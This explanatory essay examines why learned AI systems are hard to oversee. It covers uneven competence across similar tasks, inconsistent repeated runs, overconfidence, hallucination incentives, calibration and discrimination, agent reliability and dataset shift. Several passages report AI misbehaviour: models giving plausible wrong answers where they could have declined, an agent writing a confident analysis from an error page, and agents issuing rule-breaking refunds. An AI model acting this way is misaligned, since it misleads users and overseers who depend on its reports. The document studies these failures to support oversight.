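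Tseng and colleagues also found an attack without a ring, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then cannot recapture because a rule forbids repeating an earlier position. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version when it searched 512 positions a move. KataGo's network receives information about moves that this rule forbids, but Wu found that its predictions in these positions stayed the same when he changed the rule. He suspects that the network overgeneralised from the more than 99.9% of positions in which the exact form of the rule makes no difference.

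## How uneven is the competence of learned systems across similar tasks?

The Go program KataGo can beat almost any human player, but it loses to a pattern of stones that a novice can quickly learn to handle. A human master is very unlikely to have such a gap, because people usually learn easy things before hard ones. We can therefore expect a person who succeeds at a hard task to succeed at an easier one of the same kind, but that inference is much less safe for a learned system.

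A pocket calculator with an eight-digit display adds two whole numbers column by column, using the same rule in each column. It adds the two digits and any carry, writes down the last digit of the result, and carries the rest. Two digits and a carry of zero or one can combine in only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 ways. A tester who has checked all 200, and checked that each column passes its carry to the next, can safely conclude that the calculator will correctly add any two whole numbers with a total up to 99,999,999, above which it shows an error.

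Developers don't write a rule for addition into a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They train a neural network on a vast amount of text to predict the next word, and the network learns some arithmetic from the examples. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) reports that early models failed at sums as simple as 20 + 183, so nobody used them as calculators. Later models could add numbers of 50 digits or more, and people began to rely on them. But such a model might still get "Add 3913 and 92" wrong, then give the right answer when the user typed "3913 + 92 =". Although the early models were much worse at addition, their failures were easier to predict.

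### Errors on easy questions

Zhou and colleagues tested 32 language models from three families: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA, and BLOOM, from the open research project BigScience. The models date from 2020 to 2023, and the researchers excluded any that used tools or elaborate reasoning, so the results are not a guide to current systems. Some of the models were "raw", meaning they were trained only to predict text. Others were also trained to follow instructions, often with feedback from human raters.

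The researchers gave the models five kinds of task. In a first study, they measured how hard people expected the questions to be. For four of the tasks, they chose a feature of the questions that matched those expectations, such as the number of letters in an anagram. For science questions, they used people's difficulty ratings directly. They converted these measures to a scale from 0 to 100, which estimates the percentage of average people who would get the question wrong.

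| Task | Questions | What made a question harder | Example and its difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 3,142 | More carrying | 24427 + 7120 (35) |
| Anagrams | 1,570 | More letters | "ngiotuq", for "quoting" (50) |
| Geography | 2,341 | Less well-known cities | The largest city within 27 km of Toronto (92) |
| Science | 1,544 | People's own ratings | What light can do when it shines through a diamond (37) |
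| Transforming information | 730 | Longer texts and more changes | Finding the domain in an email address (39) |

The researchers put each question to the models in 15 natural phrasings and classified about 4.2 million answers as correct, incorrect or avoidant. Avoidant meant that the model declined to answer or produced text that was not an answer.

Accuracy fell as difficulty rose, with a strong correlation in every case except BLOOM on addition. A person's sense of what is hard was therefore a useful guide to how often a model would be right. But the models also failed on the easiest questions, and no LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy on them. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty. The main exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect on easy and medium questions.

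To see how human difficulty can predict accuracy without revealing where a model is safe to use, imagine two models that each answer a hundred questions in each of five difficulty bands:

| | Easiest | Second | Third | Fourth | Hardest | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Model B | 90% | 80% | 60% | 40% | 30% | 60% |

Both models are right 60% of the time and do worse on harder questions. An overseer can use model A without checking its answers in the first three bands, and should never use it in the last two, but has to check every answer from model B, even the easy ones.

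Difficulty concordance is the degree to which a system makes more errors on tasks that people find harder. Zhou and colleagues measure it by how closely a model's results fit a step pattern, in which every answer is right up to some level of difficulty and wrong beyond it. The models they tested did not fit this pattern well, and making them larger or training them to follow instructions did not improve the fit. The instruction-trained models were right more often than the raw ones, but their correct answers matched human difficulty less closely.

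Mistakes on the easiest geography questions are weak evidence that models fail at trivial tasks. The question about Toronto scored 92 for difficulty, although Toronto is a well-known city, so the geography task probably contained few questions that most people could answer. The anagrams are better evidence because they start at three letters. "Efe", which rearranges to "fee", scored 18, and the GPT models still made mistakes on easy anagrams.

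### Wrong answers in place of refusals

An overseer also needs to know what a model does when it can't give the right answer. Suppose an older model answers 40 out of 100 questions correctly, avoids 45 and gets 15 wrong, while its successor answers 65 correctly, avoids 5 and gets 30 wrong. The new model is more accurate, but it gives twice as many wrong answers. Among the questions each model didn't answer correctly, the old one gave a wrong answer to 25% (15 out of 60) and the new one to 86% (30 out of 35).

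Zhou and colleagues found a change of this kind in all three families. Instruction-trained models avoided far fewer questions than raw ones, and GPT-4 avoided hardly any, but wrong answers replaced much of the avoidance. This was worse for users because the newer models' wrong answers were plausible. The raw models had not been especially cautious, and much of their avoidance was irrelevant text, but users could see at once that it was not an answer.

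Models rarely avoided hard questions much more often than easy ones. Avoidance would still be useful if they avoided the questions they were most likely to get wrong, as the tank's controller shuts the valve when its sensor gets no echo. The researchers suspect that developers' aims explain both problems. A developer who wants high benchmark scores gains as much from a correct answer to a hard question as from a correct answer to an easy one, and training with human feedback has usually penalised answers that hedge. If so, different training could change these results.

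In a second human study, people read questions with models' outputs and marked each output correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. The dangerous mistake was to accept a wrong answer. Participants did this rarely enough for safe operation only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, whose answers are also the easiest to check. Checking that "quoting" is an anagram of "ngiotuq" only requires comparing letters, but checking an answer about the largest city near Toronto requires a map and population figures.

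Participants could tell when a question was hard, but they did not reject more answers as the questions got harder, even though more of the answers were wrong. Most participants were non-experts, and a chemist would presumably catch more chemistry mistakes. Still, many people ask chatbots about subjects they don't know well.

Rephrasing the question did not reliably solve the problem either. Instruction-trained models gave more consistent results across the 15 phrasings than raw models, but some variation remained at every level of difficulty. Some phrasings produced fewer errors on hard questions but more on easy ones, so a user who chose a phrasing because it worked on a few hard questions could do worse on the easy ones.

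### A case that misled the consultants

Competence can also be uneven between two parts of the same job. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues studied this by randomly assigning 758 consultants from the Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. *Organization Science* published the paper in 2026, but it first appeared in 2023.

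Some of the work involved developing a new product and planning how to sell it. According to Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more subtasks, worked about 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 32% higher. The other assignment was a brand strategy case in which consultants had to combine figures from a spreadsheet with subtle clues in interview notes. Here 84.5% of those without AI reached the right answer, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who had also received the introduction. If the two GPT-4 groups were the same size, their average was 65.3%, which agrees with the drop of 19 percentage points in MIT Sloan's *What is the jagged AI frontier?*

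GPT-4 handled the spreadsheet correctly but missed an important point in the interviews. Many consultants relied on its analysis and reached the wrong conclusion, with no obvious sign that the task was beyond what GPT-4 could do well. Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the boundary between what AI can and can't do well a "jagged technological frontier", because tasks that seem equally hard to a person can lie on opposite sides of it.

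The pilots who accepted a poor route from the flight-planning aid made a similar mistake, but its designers knew which weather would make it recommend a poor route. GPT-4 had no written rule from which anyone could have deduced that it would miss the clue in the interviews.

The 19-point drop comes from a single case. It is good evidence that AI can make skilled people worse at a realistic task, but we can't tell from it how often consultants meet such tasks or how large the drop would be on another one. A later model might solve this case, but that wouldn't make it any easier to tell which tasks the model would still get wrong.

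### The same request three times

The calculator gives the same total every time, but a chatbot may answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. To write each word, the chatbot calculates a probability for every word in its vocabulary, then usually picks one partly at random. A different word early on can lead to a different answer. Zhou and colleagues used a setting that removes most of this randomness, so their results provide little evidence about it.

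In *Beyond accuracy*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave each of twelve chatbots the same task three times in May and June 2026. They uploaded a 60-question medical exam and asked for a table with eight facts about each question, such as its type, score and chapter. The chatbots did not have to answer the medical questions. The researchers used the ordinary websites with default settings, as a teacher would, and counted a question as correct only if all eight entries were right.

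Five of the chatbots averaged more than 90% over the three runs, and the other seven scored below 70%. Six of the twelve show how differently they behaved:

| Chatbot | Questions returned in each run | Accuracy on the questions returned |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60, 60, 60 | 100% |
| GLM-5.1 | 60, 0, 60 | 100% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 60, 60, 0 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0, 0, 60 | 100% |
| ChatGPT GPT-5.5 | 60, 60, 60 | 26% |
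| Qwen 3.7 | 5, 5, 5 | 67% |

GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash made no mistakes in the runs they finished, but each returned nothing at least once. Gemini twice replied that it was unable to do the task, then did it perfectly. GLM rejected a type of file that it had read in the previous run. Kimi worked for six minutes before its platform cut it off for using too many steps. Kimi's failure came from the service around the model, and an engineer could trace it as easily as any other software outage. A teacher who gets an empty reply will notice and can try again.

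GPT-5.5 and Qwen failed more predictably. GPT-5.5 shortened or rewrote the list of topics that each question covered, and Qwen stopped after five questions every time. A teacher who tried either model once would have a fair idea of what to expect.

A single trial can be a poor guide to the others. A chatbot that fails one run in three will pass a one-run test two times out of three. Even after three clean runs, the calculation used earlier for a program that passes all its tests gives a 95% upper bound of about 63% on the chance of failure in each run. With some luck, a chatbot that fails more often than it succeeds could therefore match Claude's perfect record. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that three runs can show that a model sometimes fails but not how often. They also cite a study that compared single-run rankings of models with three-run rankings. The single-run ranking put at least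 one pair of models in the wrong order 83% of the time.

One failure was harder to notice because the table looked complete and correct. The examiner had labelled an introductory question "aware", the lowest of three levels of knowledge, and four of the chatbots changed the label to "master", the highest. DeepSeek-V4 did so in only one of its three runs, so a teacher who checked either of the other two would have found the right label. The error affected only one question, so it may not be common.

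### Has the unevenness shrunk?

Frontier models, the most capable at any given time, have improved greatly since GPT-4. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026) reports a gain of 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to be hard for AI and to favour human experts. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds rising scores in language, reasoning, coding and mathematics, but notes growing doubts about how reliable such tests are.

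Better average performance doesn't necessarily mean more even performance across tasks. VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts* (2026) quotes the Stanford researchers as saying that models can win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad but "still can't reliably tell time". TinyFish (2026), a company newsletter about the Stanford report, says that a leading model read 50.1% of analogue clocks correctly, compared with about 90% for people. It concludes that the unevenness is not obviously shrinking.

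Another of TinyFish's examples is weaker. On OSWorld, which tests whether a system can carry out tasks on a computer, the best score rose from 12% to 66% in about a year, close to the 72% that people scored. TinyFish says that the system still fails a third of the time on tasks that a person would handle routinely, but people also failed more than a quarter of the tasks. The averages don't show whether people and machines failed on the same ones.

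Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure unevenness directly. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, first compare a model's score on each task with human scores:

z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation.

They then take the standard deviation of the model's z-values across tasks as its jaggedness index, capping extreme values so that one superhuman skill can't dominate the result. A model with the same z-value on every task scores zero, whether it is better or worse than people.

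One worked example uses a 15-question mathematics competition, AIME 2025, and a set of visual puzzles, ARC-AGI-1. With only two tasks, the unevenness index is half the difference between a model's z-values. Gemini 2.5 Pro had z-values of 1.99 in mathematics and −1.02 on the puzzles, giving an index of about 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro had z-values of 2.29 and 0.47, so its index was lower, at 0.91. The newer model improved more on the puzzles, where the older one had been weaker.

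Two tests are far too few to establish a trend, and Morris and colleagues offer the numbers only as an illustration. The index also uses a model's average on each task, so it can't detect unevenness within a task. A model could match people's scores exactly on ten tests and still fail some easy questions in each. The public evidence from 2026 therefore shows that some large gaps are closing and others remain, but not whether the competence of frontier models has become more even overall.

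### Difficult for whom?

Some researchers think jaggedness is partly a product of measuring systems against people. Morris and colleagues call it "an inherently anthropocentric concept", since a system seems jagged only when its strengths and weaknesses differ from ours. An average person's abilities would look just as uneven if we ranked tasks by how hard they were for a machine. Their own index also depends on the human baseline. A model with full marks on both tests in the worked example would have z-values of 2.50 and 1.57, because human scores on the two tests have different averages and spreads. Its index would be 0.47, so a model that made no mistakes would still count as somewhat jagged.

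Scoring rules can have a similar effect. When Zhang and colleagues compared the output of one chatbot, Doubao, with the answer key character by character, its accuracy was 72.8%. When they ignored differences such as extra spaces, its accuracy was 99.4%.

The pocket calculator supports part of this view. It adds far better than any person but can't do much else, so its competence is more uneven than any chatbot's. This causes no trouble because everyone knows what a calculator can do, and unevenness is a problem for an overseer only when it is hard to anticipate.

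Overseers anticipate a system's failures by considering which tasks people find difficult, and they often have nothing better to use. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, argues in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* that one skill often predicts similar skills in people, but that AI systems lack this regularity. Exams for people depend on this link between skills. A bar exam samples a small part of what a lawyer needs to know, and examiners assume that candidates have not passed by memorising vast amounts of online text. Overseers could instead rank questions by how often a particular model gets them wrong. That model would then fail mostly on "difficult" questions by definition, but overseers would have to test it on the questions to learn which were difficult.

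Changing the scale also can't explain failures that depend on irrelevant details. In an experiment Mitchell describes, researchers at Apple added useless information to simple word problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, whatever size the kiwis are. Every model tested did substantially worse with such additions, though newer models may cope better. The extra detail arguably makes the problem slightly harder, since it might distract a person too. That argument doesn't apply to "Add 3913 and 92" and "3913 + 92 =", which are the same sum, or to DeepSeek's three runs, which used identical wording.

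## Why are learned systems often confident when they are wrong?

Conventional software contains many checks like the tank's alarm for impossible readings. A program that tries to divide by zero or open a missing file raises an exception, which interrupts the program and usually produces an error message. The street-camera classifier has no equivalent unless someone adds one. If a bird's nest covers the lens, the classifier still multiplies the pixel values by its weights, adds up the results, and outputs a label with a score, such as "no pedestrian, 0.97".

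Engineered systems can also fail without warning. The foam in the tank and the Patriot's clock error triggered no alarm, and Ariane 5's main computer processed diagnostic data as flight data. Developers of learned systems, meanwhile, can have a person check every photograph with a low score, and chatbots sometimes decline to answer. These measures help only if low scores and refusals tend to coincide with errors.

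### A score for every photograph

Most classifiers first calculate a raw score for each class they can recognise. A formula called softmax then converts the raw scores f₁, f₂, …, f_K into percentages:

confidence in class k = e^(f_k) / (e^(f₁) + e^(f₂) + … + e^(f_K)).

Softmax converts a classifier's raw scores into percentages that always add up to 100%, so the classifier has to divide all its confidence among the classes its developers chose. Suppose a network that recognises only cats, dogs and horses receives a photograph of a teapot and calculates raw scores of 2, 1 and 0. Softmax turns these into 67% cat, 24% dog and 9% horse. No part of the output means "none of these". The developers could add a fourth class for everything else, but they would then need training examples of everything else.

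The percentages depend on the gaps between the raw scores. If the scores for the teapot were 20, 10 and 0, the network would label it a cat with 99.995% confidence. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a very common type of network produces large gaps for inputs unlike anything in its training data.

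A ReLU network alternates weighted sums with a step that replaces every negative number with zero. As long as the same numbers stay negative, each class's raw score changes at a constant rate as the input changes. If all the pixel values in an image are multiplied by a steadily growing factor, the numbers eventually stop changing sign and the rates stay fixed. If the cat score then rises by 3 for each further step and the dog score by 2, the gap between them grows by 1 a step without limit, and the confidence in "cat" approaches 100%. This result requires only the mild condition that no two classes have exactly the same rates. Dividing all the raw scores by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, only delays the effect.

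A radial basis function network doesn't behave this way. Its raw scores depend on how close the input is to the training examples and fade to zero far from all of them, so its confidence spreads evenly over the classes. The proof also doesn't apply directly to photographs, because a pixel can't be brighter than white. Hein and colleagues therefore trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, and measured its confidence on other images. They trained a second network on the same photographs plus random noise, aiming to make its confidence equal across all classes when the input was noise.

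| Images | Average confidence, ordinary training | Average confidence, with noise in training |
|---|---|---|
| New photographs of the ten classes | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 26.3% |
| Photographs of other kinds of object | 76.4% | 76.4% |
| Random noise | 82.5% | 10.0% |

With ten classes, the lowest possible confidence is 10%, so the remedy worked perfectly on noise and quite well on house numbers. It did not reduce accuracy, but it made no difference on photographs of other objects, which resemble the training images much more closely.

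The man in the grey coat is an even harder case. He belongs to a class the network knows and stands in an ordinary street, so distance from the training data can't explain why the classifier would miss him with a score of 0.97. A likelier explanation is that the score and the label come from the same calculation, so whatever leads the network to the wrong label also raises that label's score. Even on new photographs of its own ten classes, the first network had an average confidence of 94.9% but labelled only 91.1% correctly.

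### An exam that rewards guessing

Unlike the cat-dog-horse network, a language model can write "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) examine why models so rarely do. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. Researchers call such a plausible falsehood a hallucination.

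Part of the explanation is pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Sentences that begin "She was born on" nearly always continue with a date, so a good imitation does too, but the text contains no pattern from which to predict a stranger's birthday. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for such arbitrary facts, the error rate after pretraining should be at least about as high as the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, we should expect at least about 20% of the model's answers about birthdays to be wrong. The result uses an idea that goes back to Alan Turing, that when a sample contains many things seen only once, it has probably missed many more.

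The bound applies only to models that imitate their training text well. A program that looked up the answers to a fixed list of questions and replied "I don't know" to all others would never hallucinate, but it would imitate human writing poorly. So hallucination isn't inevitable, and the later stages of training could in principle remove most of it.

Kalai and colleagues argue that the later stages of training often encourage models to guess rather than admit uncertainty, because developers compare models on tests that give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

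To see what difference the marking makes, suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

This is more than zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. So answering pays only if the chance of being right exceeds t. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model that is 80% likely to be right would then expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point for answering, and should say that it doesn't know. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points, and the same model would expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its formula gives 3.)

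On most tests t is zero, so the expected score for a guess is p, the chance that it is right. Even a birthday picked at random has a one in 365 chance of being right, so guessing always has a higher expected score than not answering.

The effect on a ranking can be large. Imagine two models that can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and have a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the rest correctly. The first leaves those 40 blank and scores 60. The second guesses and scores 70 on average, so it ranks higher, although it gives 30 wrong answers. With a penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer, the second would score 70 − 90 = −20. Kalai and colleagues propose adding such penalties to the main tests and stating the threshold t in the instructions, so that a model can adjust to it.

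Their argument shows which behaviour earns the most points, but it doesn't measure how much of the overconfidence in real models comes from optimising for those points. They reprint one OpenAI result that fits their argument. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy well after pretraining, but less well after reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward preferred answers. But that stage changes many things at once. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points instead to training with human feedback, which Zhou and colleagues also suspected, because raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Changing how the public tests are marked would not remove that incentive.

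### Errors that read like answers

Overconfidence makes a wrong answer look like a right one. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) describes a customer who asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling to a funeral. The chatbot replied that he could claim the discount as a refund after his trip, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. He bought a full-price ticket, but the airline refused the refund because its policy excluded claims after travel. A tribunal ordered the airline to pay damages. The chatbot had answered his question in clear English, with no sign that he should check the answer.

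A system can also hide an internal error by converting it into fluent, believable output, which *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) calls a "fail-plausible" failure. Wu runs an agent, a program in which a language model carries out tasks with software tools, and has recorded its failures. Once, the agent received an error page instead of the content it needed and wrote an analysis of a "platform crisis" based on that page. An ordinary program might have stopped when it received the page, but conventional code can also fail this way. In another incident, a plain script filled a gap with text that looked like a review.

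In Wu's earlier study of the same system, a person reading the output found about 70% of the failures that had raised no useful alarm, although thousands of automated tests had passed. This is weak evidence about learned systems in general, because it concerns one system, and Wu designed it, operated it and classified its failures, with an AI collaborator that also drafted the paper. Of the 24 incidents in the later study, 16 left no sign in the output, because the cause was something like a program that had quietly stopped running. These records show that fail-plausible errors occur and that ordinary tests can miss them, but not how common they are elsewhere.

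### Calibration and discrimination

An overseer who can't recognise a wrong answer by reading it could still use a confidence score, if the score is good. There are two ways to judge a score, and a system can do well on one while failing on the other.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and observed accuracy, taken over many cases. To measure it, sort the answers into groups with similar confidence, for instance 80–90% and 90–100%. If group b contains n_b of the N answers, then

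calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy in group b − average confidence in group b|,

where the sum runs over all the groups. A perfectly calibrated system has an error of zero.

Discrimination is the ability of the score to rank correct outputs above wrong ones. Pair every right answer with every wrong one, and count the pairs in which the right answer has the higher score, with a tie counting as half:

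discrimination = (pairs ranked correctly + ½ × tied pairs) / (right answers × wrong answers).

This is the AUC that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used for chest X-rays, but here it measures how well a ranking separates right answers from wrong ones, rather than sick patients from healthy ones. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0.5.

Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, states 90% confidence in each, and gets 900 right. Its calibration is perfect because its stated confidence matches its accuracy. But its discrimination is only 0.5, because every pairing of a right answer with a wrong one is a tie. The overseer knows that about 100 answers are wrong but can't tell from the stated confidence which ones to check.

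This system, A, and two others, B and C, each get 900 answers right. System B assigns 60% confidence to every right answer and 50% to every wrong one. System C assigns 99% confidence to 800 answers, 8 of them wrong, and 54% to the other 200, 92 of them wrong.

| System | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score | Errors found by checking the 200 least confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
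| A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.090 | About 20 |
| B | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.169 | 100 |
| C | 0 | 0.90 | 0.058 | 92 |

B's percentages are badly wrong, but an overseer can use them to find every error. With a record of past answers, the overseer could also correct the percentages by reading "60%" as "right" and "50%" as "wrong". Relabelling can't help with A, which gives every answer the same number. An overseer can therefore use calibrated percentages to estimate how often a system fails, but needs discrimination to judge whether a particular answer is wrong.

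The Brier score, a common measure that combines the two, is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A lower score is better. C has the lowest score, but A's is lower than B's, even though A's stated confidence is no help in finding errors.

Many users never see a numerical score and have to judge an answer's reliability by its wording. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) measured how well wording separates right answers from wrong ones. Language models used hedges such as "I think" in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedging was therefore a weak signal of error, with a discrimination of only 0.56, and about three-quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedge at all. When a question left out something essential, such as which person it referred to, only 27 of 471 answers stated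 an assumption or mentioned that something was missing.

### Fifteen agents, five runs each

Rabanser and colleagues tested whether the reliability of agents has kept up with their accuracy. They ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to search the web, read files and reason in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent handles an airline's customer service and must change bookings or issue refunds according to a written policy. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24.

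Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data, and made a fifth of tool calls fail. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence in its solution from 0 to 100. Examining a model's internal calculations, or training a separate program to predict its errors, might work better than asking the agent, but most customers can't see inside the models and have no such program.

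From these results the researchers calculated twelve measures of four properties:

| Property | What the measures cover | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (four measures) | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and cost the same | Outcomes often differed; agents chose similar actions but varied the order |
| Robustness (three) | How much accuracy survives tool failures, new data formats and reworded instructions | Tool failures and formats did little harm; the effect of rewording varied widely between models |
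| Predictability (three) | Calibration, discrimination and Brier score | Calibration improved in recent models; discrimination did not improve consistently |
| Safety (two) | How often agents break rules, and how serious the violations are | Recent models broke fewer rules; on τ-bench, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation |

Rabanser and colleagues measure outcome consistency by calculating (2s − 1)² for each task, where s is the share of runs that succeed, and averaging the results. An agent scores 1 on a task if all five runs succeed or all five fail, since either result is repeatable. It scores 0.36 if four runs succeed and 0.04 if three do. Outcome consistency stayed low across all the models, including the most recent, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that a larger model has more ways of solving a task, so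 its runs vary more.

Calibration showed clearer progress. Early models often gave high confidence ratings to tasks they had failed, while the ratings of recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models, came closer to their actual success rates. On GAIA, Claude Opus 4.7 even underestimated its success rate. Faulty tests may also have caused some of the apparent overconfidence in earlier results. Calibration improved markedly when the researchers removed the 24 faulty tasks from τ-bench, because an agent looks overconfident if it solves a task but is marked wrong due to an error in the answer key.

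Discrimination, however, did not noticeably improve on GAIA, and in some of the newest models it got worse. These agents became better at estimating how often they succeed without getting better at identifying the tasks they had failed. On τ-bench, the researchers report that discrimination generally improved in recent models, but their detailed results show that all the agents were severely overconfident. For most of them, setting aside the lowest-rated answers raised accuracy no more than setting aside answers at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. With 26 tasks, a few unusual cases can shift these figures considerably.

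Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose steadily on both. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge several limits to this result. Two sets of tasks cover little of what agents do, and the researchers ran each set with only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. A language model judged the safety violations and may have made mistakes. The researchers chose the measures partly by judgement. They also turned off the random choice of words where the models allowed it, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent than these. The self-ratings have another drawback for an overseer, because they arrive after the agent has finished, when it may already have issued a refund.

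Separate measures of reliability are useful because two agents with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how reliable they are. If both succeed in 60% of runs on 100 tasks, one may solve the same 60 tasks every time, while the other has a 60% chance on each, so no task is safe to give it. The measures would be redundant for a model that is always right, since it would be perfectly consistent and could state 100% confidence in everything and be perfectly calibrated. Rabanser and colleagues accept this, but argue that current models are far from that point and that developers keep designing harder tasks as models improve.

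The reply is convincing, and higher accuracy can make discrimination, the ability to give wrong answers lower confidence than right ones, matter more to whoever checks the answers. Suppose an agent states the same confidence in all of its 1,000 answers, and a checker reads them in random order. If 900 are right, the checker finds an error about once every ten answers. If 999 are right, there is much less harm to prevent, but the checker has to read about 500 answers, on average, to find the one error.

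## What happens when the world changes after a model is deployed?

Calibration and discrimination, like accuracy, describe how a model performed on a particular set of cases. A hospital that installs a model because of its good scores assumes that next year's patients will resemble those cases. Distribution shift, which medical researchers usually call dataset shift, is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use.

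### Three things that can change

Let X stand for what a model receives about a patient, such as temperature, heart rate and blood results. Let Y stand for what it has to predict, here whether the patient has sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator* defines a dataset shift as a difference between training and test data in the joint distribution P(X, Y), which gives the probability of every combination of readings and outcome. We can split that distribution in two ways:

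P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X) = P(Y) × P(X|Y).

P(Y|X) is the probability that a patient with certain readings has sepsis, and P(X|Y) is the probability of those readings given whether the patient has sepsis.

In the simplest kind of shift, only the distribution of the inputs, P(X), changes. For example, a hospital might open a ward for elderly people, while a patient with given readings remains as likely to have sepsis as before. This kind of shift occurred at the depot, where the street-camera classifier made more errors only because more of the photographs were taken at night.

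The prevalence of the outcome, P(Y), can also change. Sepsis may become rarer but look the same when it does occur.

Finally, the relation P(Y|X) can change, so that the same readings indicate a different risk. Suppose 30 of every 100 patients with a high fever and fast breathing had bacterial sepsis in 2019, but only 10 in the following spring, because a new virus was causing the same symptoms. A model that learned the old relation would still give each of these patients a 30% risk. Whether the relation changes depends partly on the model's inputs. If X had included a test for the virus, the old relation might have held for patients who tested negative.

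### The same alarm for a rarer disease

A drop in prevalence alone can make an alarm much less useful. Suppose an alarm goes off for 80% of patients with sepsis (its sensitivity) and stays silent for 90% of patients without it (its specificity). The table shows what happens among 1,000 patients when prevalence falls from 10% to 2%.

| | 10% have sepsis | 2% have sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 100 | 20 |
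| Correct alerts | 80 | 16 |
| False alerts | 90 | 98 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 47% | 14% |
| Share of all patients classified correctly | 89.0% | 89.8% |

In general, with prevalence p,

share of alerts that are right = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)).

Nearly half of the model's alerts used to be for patients with sepsis. Now only one in seven is, although the model has not changed. Overall accuracy has risen slightly, because patients without sepsis are easier for the model to classify and they now make up a larger share of patients. The AUC, which compares the scores of patients with and without sepsis, has stayed the same, so a manager tracking either figure would see nothing wrong.

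Stated probabilities also become misleading. If the model was well calibrated at the old prevalence, Bayes' rule tells us to multiply the odds it gives each patient by

(0.02 / 0.98) / (0.10 / 0.90) ≈ 0.18.

A patient with a stated risk of 50% has odds of 1 to 1. The corrected odds are 0.18 to 1, or a risk of about 16%. This correction is easy for someone who knows the new prevalence, but finding the prevalence requires counting how many patients really had sepsis.

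### Why nothing raises an alarm

The model calculates each score from one patient's readings and from parameters that its developers fixed at the end of training. Neither includes the number of patients who turned out to have sepsis this month. The same readings therefore produce the same score, whatever else has changed in the hospital.

People can add a monitor outside the model. In the example above, the share of patients with an alert falls from 17.0% to 11.4%, which a simple count of alerts would reveal. But the count wouldn't show whether sepsis has become rarer or the alarm has begun to miss cases. If only P(Y|X) changes, the readings and alerts keep the same distribution, so monitoring them won't reveal the change. The overseer has to compare predictions with outcomes.

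The outcomes needed to check a model's predictions often arrive late. A bank that predicts whether borrowers will repay a five-year loan may wait years to find out, so its newest complete error rate describes people who borrowed under earlier economic conditions.

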